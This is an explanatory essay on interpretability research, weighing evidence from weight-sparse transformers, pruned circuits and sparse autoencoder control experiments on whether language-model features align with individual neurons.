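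This constraint gives both neurons and residual coordinates a special role. If a neuron reads from three coordinates of the residual stream, its weight vector has three nonzero entries, but after a random rotation of the stream nearly all the entries would be nonzero. The rotated model would compute the same function but violate the constraint. A neuron also needs a separate nonzero weight for each coordinate it reads, so reading a feature spread over hundreds of coordinates would take hundreds of weights.

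Gao and colleagues built 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers, such as whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task under mean ablation. The sparse models' circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of dense models with similar overall loss.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 units and 9 connections. In the first MLP, one neuron detects quotation marks and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal, which determines the closing mark. A circuit that counts nested brackets also depends on particular residual coordinates that respond to an opening bracket. When Gao and colleagues checked units on ordinary training text, some but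 not all responded to exactly one thing. They also report that the residual stream's kurtosis rose as weights became sparser. That rise could again reflect a few outliers, so the coordinates with recognisable meanings are better evidence.

With the total number of parameters fixed, sparser weights made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. Wider models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues could not scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable. They think the approach is so inefficient that such models are unlikely ever to match the best dense ones.

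### Whether the small circuits are real

The search for small circuits may find computations that the original model doesn't perform. It adjusts which units to keep until those units do the task, so it can select combinations that only work once the rest of the model is frozen. A 2026 replication with models trained on simple stories confirmed that sparse models usually have smaller circuits, but also found clear signs of this problem.

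In one nonsense task, the model had to answer "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. A pruned circuit of about 30 units did this with over 95% accuracy, although nothing in the training text would have taught the model to do it. The ordinary version, with "he" and "she", took about 10 units. Some units also responded differently in the pruned circuit than in the full model. One responded to female names in the circuit but to male names in the full model. Many circuits that did well on sentences about a man and a woman failed almost completely when both people had the same gender, while the full model got 81% of those sentences right.

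The replication froze unused units at zero, whereas Gao and colleagues froze them at their averages. Using zero usually gave smaller circuits, and it may have made the problem worse. The objection also concerns the search rather than the training. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines single weights instead of whole circuits, and finds that a substantial share of the nonzero weights can be explained individually, far more than in dense models. Forced sparsity probably makes a model's parts easier to interpret, even if some published circuits misrepresent how the parts work together.

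### What the extra pressure implies about ordinary training

If ordinary training already gave every feature its own neuron and every neuron a few clear connections, forcing weights to zero should have changed little. The large difference between sparse and dense models is therefore evidence against a very strong bias toward the neuron basis in ordinary training. But the factor of 16 does not measure how weak that bias is.

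Gao and colleagues measure a circuit's size by counting connections rather than neurons. If 20 neurons in a dense model each read from the same 20 residual coordinates, the circuit has 400 connections. A sparse circuit with the same neurons and coordinates but only 25 connections would be 16 times smaller. Dense models may well have circuits with few neurons but many connections, since Arora and colleagues found that about 200 neurons could account for subject-verb agreement but that the connections between neurons were far less sparse.

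Limiting the number of nonzero weights also let the researchers make the sparse models much wider, so each layer had more neurons available for individual features. Some of the improvement could come from easing the shortage of neurons instead of from overcoming a tendency to spread features out. The researchers also allowed only about a quarter of the activations at each point to be nonzero, which directly favours the neuron axes.

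For the same reasons, the loss of capability can't be attributed to alignment alone. A model that can use only one weight in 1,000 would probably predict worse even if its features could lie in any direction. In the toy models of Jermyn and colleagues, where the number of weights stayed the same, the neuron-aligned solutions had slightly lower loss than the others.

A fairer measure of the bias would keep the width and the number of weights fixed, add a weak pressure toward the axes, and record how far the features move and how much the loss rises. If ordinary training leaves features close to the neuron axes, a small push should align many of them with almost no increase in loss. If the features need a strong push and the loss rises steadily with it, the network was using the directions between the axes.

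## Control experiments on sparse autoencoders themselves

Measuring how far features move under such a pressure requires locating them, and researchers mostly rely on SAEs to do that. But an SAE can produce latents off the neuron axes even when every feature lies on an axis.

### How two neurons can become one diagonal latent

Suppose feature A is the only feature on neuron 1, feature B is the only feature on neuron 2, and both are present at strength 1. Two latents on the neuron axes reconstruct the activations (1, 1) with a value of 1 each, which adds 2 to the L1 penalty. One latent halfway between the axes, along (0.71, 0.71), reconstructs them equally well with a value of 1.41, which adds only 1.41. The penalty therefore favours the off-axis direction. For n such features that always occur together, the penalty is n with latents on the neuron axes and √n with a single off-axis latent.

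The size of this incentive depends on how often the features occur together. If A and B always occur together, the diagonal latent cuts the penalty by 29%. If they occur independently, each on 1% of inputs, an SAE could keep both axis latents and add a diagonal one for inputs with both features, but that would cut the penalty by only about 0.3%.

Demian Till predicted this kind of merging in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*. Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) tested the prediction in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. They used the basic toy model of Elhage and colleagues with four features, split into two sets of two. Every input contained one feature from each set, like a shape and a colour. The model stored the two features of each set in opposite directions along one line, and the two lines were at right angles. SAEs trained on the model's two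 hidden dimensions mostly found the diagonals between the lines.

In the discussion below the post, a commenter derived the saving from 2 to 1.41 but also criticised the experiment. The two features on an input always had the same strength, so every activation vector lay on a diagonal, and the diagonals were arguably the real features of the data. Anders agreed. Similarly, it is hard to say why two neurons that always fire in the same proportion should count as two features.

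In a second experiment, the two strengths varied independently, and the SAEs found the diagonals even more reliably. The penalty can explain this too. With strengths u and v, the penalty is u + v for latents on the lines and √2 times the larger strength for diagonal latents. If both strengths are uniform between 0 and 1, the penalty averages 1 for latents on the lines and 0.94 for diagonal latents.

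Some SAEs still learned diagonal latents when 75% of the inputs contained only one feature. The average penalty is then lower for latents on the lines (about 0.63) than for diagonal ones (about 0.77), because rebuilding a single feature takes two diagonal latents. These SAEs had probably settled on a poor solution, and Till commented that many SAEs in the first experiment had also missed the best one. Anders and colleagues also tried Till's proposed remedy, a penalty on latents that aren't orthogonal, but it didn't help because the diagonals are just as orthogonal as the lines.

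### When SAEs separate the features

In *A is for Absorption* (2024), an SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. But when one feature occurred only together with another, as "short" occurs only with "starts with S", the SAE merged the general feature into the specific latent and switched the general latent off whenever the specific one was active. If each feature had its own neuron, the general latent would lie on an axis and the specific latent would lie halfway between two axes.

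Larger sets of features should also help SAEs find the individual features. Two sets of 10 contain 20 features but 100 possible pairs, so each pair is much rarer than each feature. Anders and colleagues expect SAEs to succeed in that case, though perhaps not when two particular features nearly always occur together.

An SAE with too few latents can mix correlated features in a single latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, trained SAEs with one latent on two features. When the features were independent, the latent matched the more common one exactly. When the second feature occurred on a fifth of the inputs that contained the first, and never without it, the latent included some of the second because this reduced the reconstruction error. If the features lay on two neuron axes, the latent's entries on those axes would be about 0.97 and 0.24. An SAE with a latent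 for each feature avoided this mixing when the features were merely correlated. However, when one feature always implies another, absorption still occurs, and it gets worse in wider SAEs.

Chanin and colleagues looked for this mixing in Gemma 2 2B by adding 64 latents to trained SAEs, continuing training, and measuring how far the old decoder vectors moved along the new ones. The movement was much smaller in wide SAEs but exceeded the random baseline even with 65,536 latents.

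A TopK SAE has no L1 penalty, so merging features doesn't reduce its loss as long as k is large enough for all the features present. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) tested a related design, BatchTopK, which limits the average number of active latents across a batch. The data had 50 correlated features, of which 11 were present on average. When the SAE's limit was also 11, it learned every feature exactly. With a lower limit, every latent mixed in parts of correlated features, while with a higher one, many latents were still correct but others were mixtures. Nobody knows the right limit for a language model. Chanin and colleagues also found more mixing with BatchTopK than with an L1 penalty.

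Merging is therefore a plausible explanation for latents that lie somewhat off the neuron axes, but a less plausible one for latents spread across many neurons. For merging to explain a dense latent in Nanda's replication, the latent would have to combine at least 29 features, each with its own neuron. If 29 neurons fire together so reliably that one latent can replace them, they may well represent one feature.

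### Planted features that most SAEs miss

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations with known features. They gave 3,200 features random directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 present on each input. Each SAE had 3,200 latents, with the correct number active. They measured reconstruction by explained variance, which is 0 for always guessing the average and 1 for perfect reconstruction. They counted a feature as recovered if its cosine similarity with at least one decoder vector was above 0.8.

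When all 3,200 features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK recovered 3. Yet BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka still explained about 67% of the variance. In a more realistic version, the features ranged from very rare to fairly common. All four designs explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others recovered 7% to 9%, almost all of them common ones.

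Reconstruction can be fairly good in this setting because a few features account for most occurrences. With the frequencies Korznikov and colleagues used, the most common 8% of features make up about 55% of all occurrences, so an SAE can miss the other 92% and still find the features that matter on most inputs.

Features in the test also interfere heavily with each other. With 20 features present in 100 dimensions, the interference on an absent feature is typically about 0.45, nearly half the strength of a real signal. In the SAEs that the same researchers trained on Gemma 2 2B, 160 latents share 2,304 dimensions, so the interference would be about 0.26 if their directions were random. Recovery may therefore be easier in a language model, although real features are also correlated, which the test leaves out. TopK succeeded when the features were equally common, so the task was not impossible.

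### Random directions with nearly the same scores

Since nobody knows the true features of a language model, Korznikov and colleagues compared fully trained SAEs with versions whose training was restricted. One version kept the decoder vectors fixed at random directions, and another kept the encoder vectors fixed at random directions. A third trained the decoder vectors but kept each one's cosine similarity to its random starting direction at 0.8 or more. All the SAEs took residual stream activations as input.

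The table gives results for BatchTopK at layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The probing test picks the single latent that best separates texts with and without some property, and random guessing scores 0.5. The editing test swaps latent values to change one fact about a subject, such as the country Paris is in, while leaving other facts unchanged.

| Measure | Fully trained | Decoder near random start | Decoder fixed | Encoder fixed |
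|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Probing | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

In the headline results, the baselines score 0.87 on automated interpretability and trained SAEs score 0.90. The headline figures for different metrics come from different baselines. The fixed random decoder nearly matches the trained SAE on probing (0.69 against 0.72) but does much worse on editing. The decoder allowed small movements matches the trained SAE on editing (0.73 against 0.72). Across two layers of Gemma and one of Llama 3 8B, trained SAEs did significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. Learning the directions helps, but less than one would expect if the scores depended on finding the model's own features.

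Latents that stay near a random direction may also contain a good deal of learned structure. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that a true feature has almost no chance of having a cosine of 0.8 or more with any starting direction. But a decoder vector with a cosine of 0.8 to its starting direction has only 64% of its squared length along that direction. The remaining 36% could lie along a feature, which would give the latent a cosine of 0.6 with that feature.

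The fixed 64% is the more worrying part for the question of alignment. If features lay on neuron axes, an SAE restricted in this way could reach a cosine of only about 0.6 or 0.7 with them, however interpretable its latents were. By the earlier estimate for Nanda's replication, noise would have to make up about two thirds of a decoder vector's squared weight to make a feature on one neuron look dense. The fixed share in this baseline is close to that, and the baseline still gets high scores.

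Ordinary SAEs may also keep much of their random initialization. Korznikov and colleagues report that one JumpReLU SAE's reconstruction had almost stopped improving after 10% of training, when its decoder vectors still had cosine similarities near 0.8 with their initial directions. They don't give the figure for the end of training, and nobody has made this measurement on Nanda's SAE.

One way to check is to train two SAEs from different random starts and compare their decoder vectors. *Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* did this and found that, when compute was limited, the similarity was within 1.5% of that between random dictionaries, even though reconstruction seemed to have converged. Bricken and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.72 between latents from two transformers, but they compared when the latents were active, which can be reproducible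 even if the decoder vectors are not.

Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not a verdict on SAEs themselves. The benchmarks may be too insensitive to detect differences between SAEs. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited SAEBench, the source of the probing and editing tests. He found that two of its other metrics were unfit for use and that the rest were noisier and less able to tell SAEs apart than researchers had assumed. Similar scores on an insensitive test don't show that two SAEs are equally good, but they also provide no evidence that the trained one is better.

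### Interpretable latents without a trained model

As another control, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK SAEs normally on the residual streams of Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. In the larger models, the latents scored about as well on the fuzzing test as those from the trained models. The scores fell to near chance only when they kept the trained weights but gave each token a new random embedding every time it appeared.

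Even in a transformer with random weights, activations depend on the current token. An SAE can find that structure, and latents for single tokens get high interpretability scores, as they did in the shuffled model of Bricken and colleagues. Heap and colleagues found that latents from random models stayed tied to one or a few tokens at every depth, while those from trained models responded to a wider range of tokens in later layers. SAEs therefore find something different in trained models, but the interpretability score doesn't capture the difference.

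According to a comment on *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE = dead salmon news?*, researchers who work on SAEs, including Adam Karvonen and Sam Marks, accepted the results but attributed them partly to the automated scoring. But Heap and colleagues report that Karvonen's own work on chess found SAEs much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. They add that the difference may be easier to see in chess, because useful chess concepts need not be rare in the data, whereas concepts in language usually are.

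A transformer with random weights has no learned preference for neurons. If SAEs find interpretable off-axis latents in such a model too, we can't use their presence in a trained model to determine whether training created such a preference.

The worry also applies to trained models. The forum post *Are the features learned by the model the same as the features learned by SAEs?* imagines training a model on text without Wikipedia, then training an SAE on the model's activations on text that includes Wikipedia. The SAE may find a latent for Wikipedia's citation style because that style is common in the SAE's data, even though the model never learned to represent it. The post proposes a stricter test of whether one could tell real latents from invented ones by looking at the model's weights. It also cites experiments in which changes along SAE directions had unusual effects on a model, which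 is some evidence that the model processes those directions differently from arbitrary ones.

### Latents with the right direction that never fire

Causal experiments can test whether an SAE has found something the model uses. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026), an independent audit, did this in a toy model whose true features are known. The model compressed 32 features into 8 dimensions and represented 22 of them well. Bal trained TopK SAEs with 128 latents, matched each feature to the decoder vector with the largest absolute cosine similarity, and counted a value of at least 0.90 as recovery. Bal then presented each feature alone and checked whether its latent fired, whether removing the latent's value reduced the feature in the output, and whether raising the value increased it.

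With four active latents per input, the SAE recovered all 22 features, but two of the matched latents never fired for their features. The model had stored these two features in directions opposite to those of two others. The SAE used one latent for each pair, and a latent can fire for only one of two opposite directions. Setting the latent's value below zero still produced the missing feature in the output. This failure does not matter for locating features, because both features in a pair lie on the same line as the decoder vector.

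With 13 active latents per input, the results were worse and less stable. The abstract says that up to 77% of the recovered features in this SAE had latents that never fired, but the 77% refers to 17 of all 22 matched latents, and only one of those 17 passed the bar for recovery. When Bal repeated the experiment with fully reproducible computations, the SAE recovered 18 features, three of which had latents that never fired. Earlier runs with the same setting had recovered only about 11% of the features. Bal attributes the change to the new run reaching different weights, but a difference this large makes the exact rates unreliable.

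Bal also tested 83 concepts in a published SAE for GPT-2 small. The true concept directions in that model are unknown, so Bal estimated each one from eight sentences with the concept and eight without it. Only seven of the estimated directions reached a cosine similarity of 0.5 with a latent, and one of those seven latents never fired for its concept. Errors in the estimates could explain the poor matches.

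Researchers often combine claims about a decoder vector's direction with claims about how its latent responds. The audit is small, but it shows that the direction can be right while the latent fails to respond. Korznikov and colleagues' baselines suggest that a latent can also respond sensibly when its decoder vector points in a largely random direction.

### What better scores than neurons say about location

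An interpretability score measures how well people or models can describe the inputs that activate a latent. Those inputs depend on the encoder, but researchers use the decoder to measure alignment with the neuron axes. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the decoder vector points along a feature, and even weaker evidence about how many neurons that feature uses.

Neurons' low scores count against the strong claim that every feature has its own neuron, at least if features are easy to describe. But they can't distinguish a layer whose features spread over all its neurons from a very sparse layer whose features share neurons, like the earlier example with 16 features on each neuron.

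This doesn't matter for some uses of SAEs. *Position* (2025), which recommends them for discovering unknown concepts, defines a feature as the activation of a latent. Under that definition, a latent can help find patterns in data without matching anything in the model, but where the latent lies is not evidence of where the model's features lie.

Random errors in an SAE's decoder vectors are also far more likely to move an aligned latent off its neuron axis than to move an off-axis latent onto one, because nearly all directions in a wide layer lie off the axes. When an SAE merges correlated features that lie on different axes, the resulting latent points between those axes. The 3.9% of latents that Nanda assigned to single neurons may therefore underestimate the share of features that have their own neuron, although feature splitting could bias the figure the other way.

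One could estimate this error by placing known features on the neuron axes of an artificial layer, making them co-occur about as often as features in text do, and training an SAE on the layer's activations. If most latents came out dense, we could infer little about the model from Nanda's 92%. If most came out close to the axes, the 92% would be much better evidence that features in his model spread widely. None of the controls described here provides this estimate, because they used either the residual stream or artificial data without features fixed to neuron axes.

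The evidence for the best-documented individual latents depends less on these statistics. Bricken and colleagues searched the layer and found no neurons that respond mainly to Arabic. They should have found some if their Arabic latent had combined several Arabic features that each had its own neuron. The search used the neurons' own activity, so its result would stand even if the latent's decoder vector were inaccurate.
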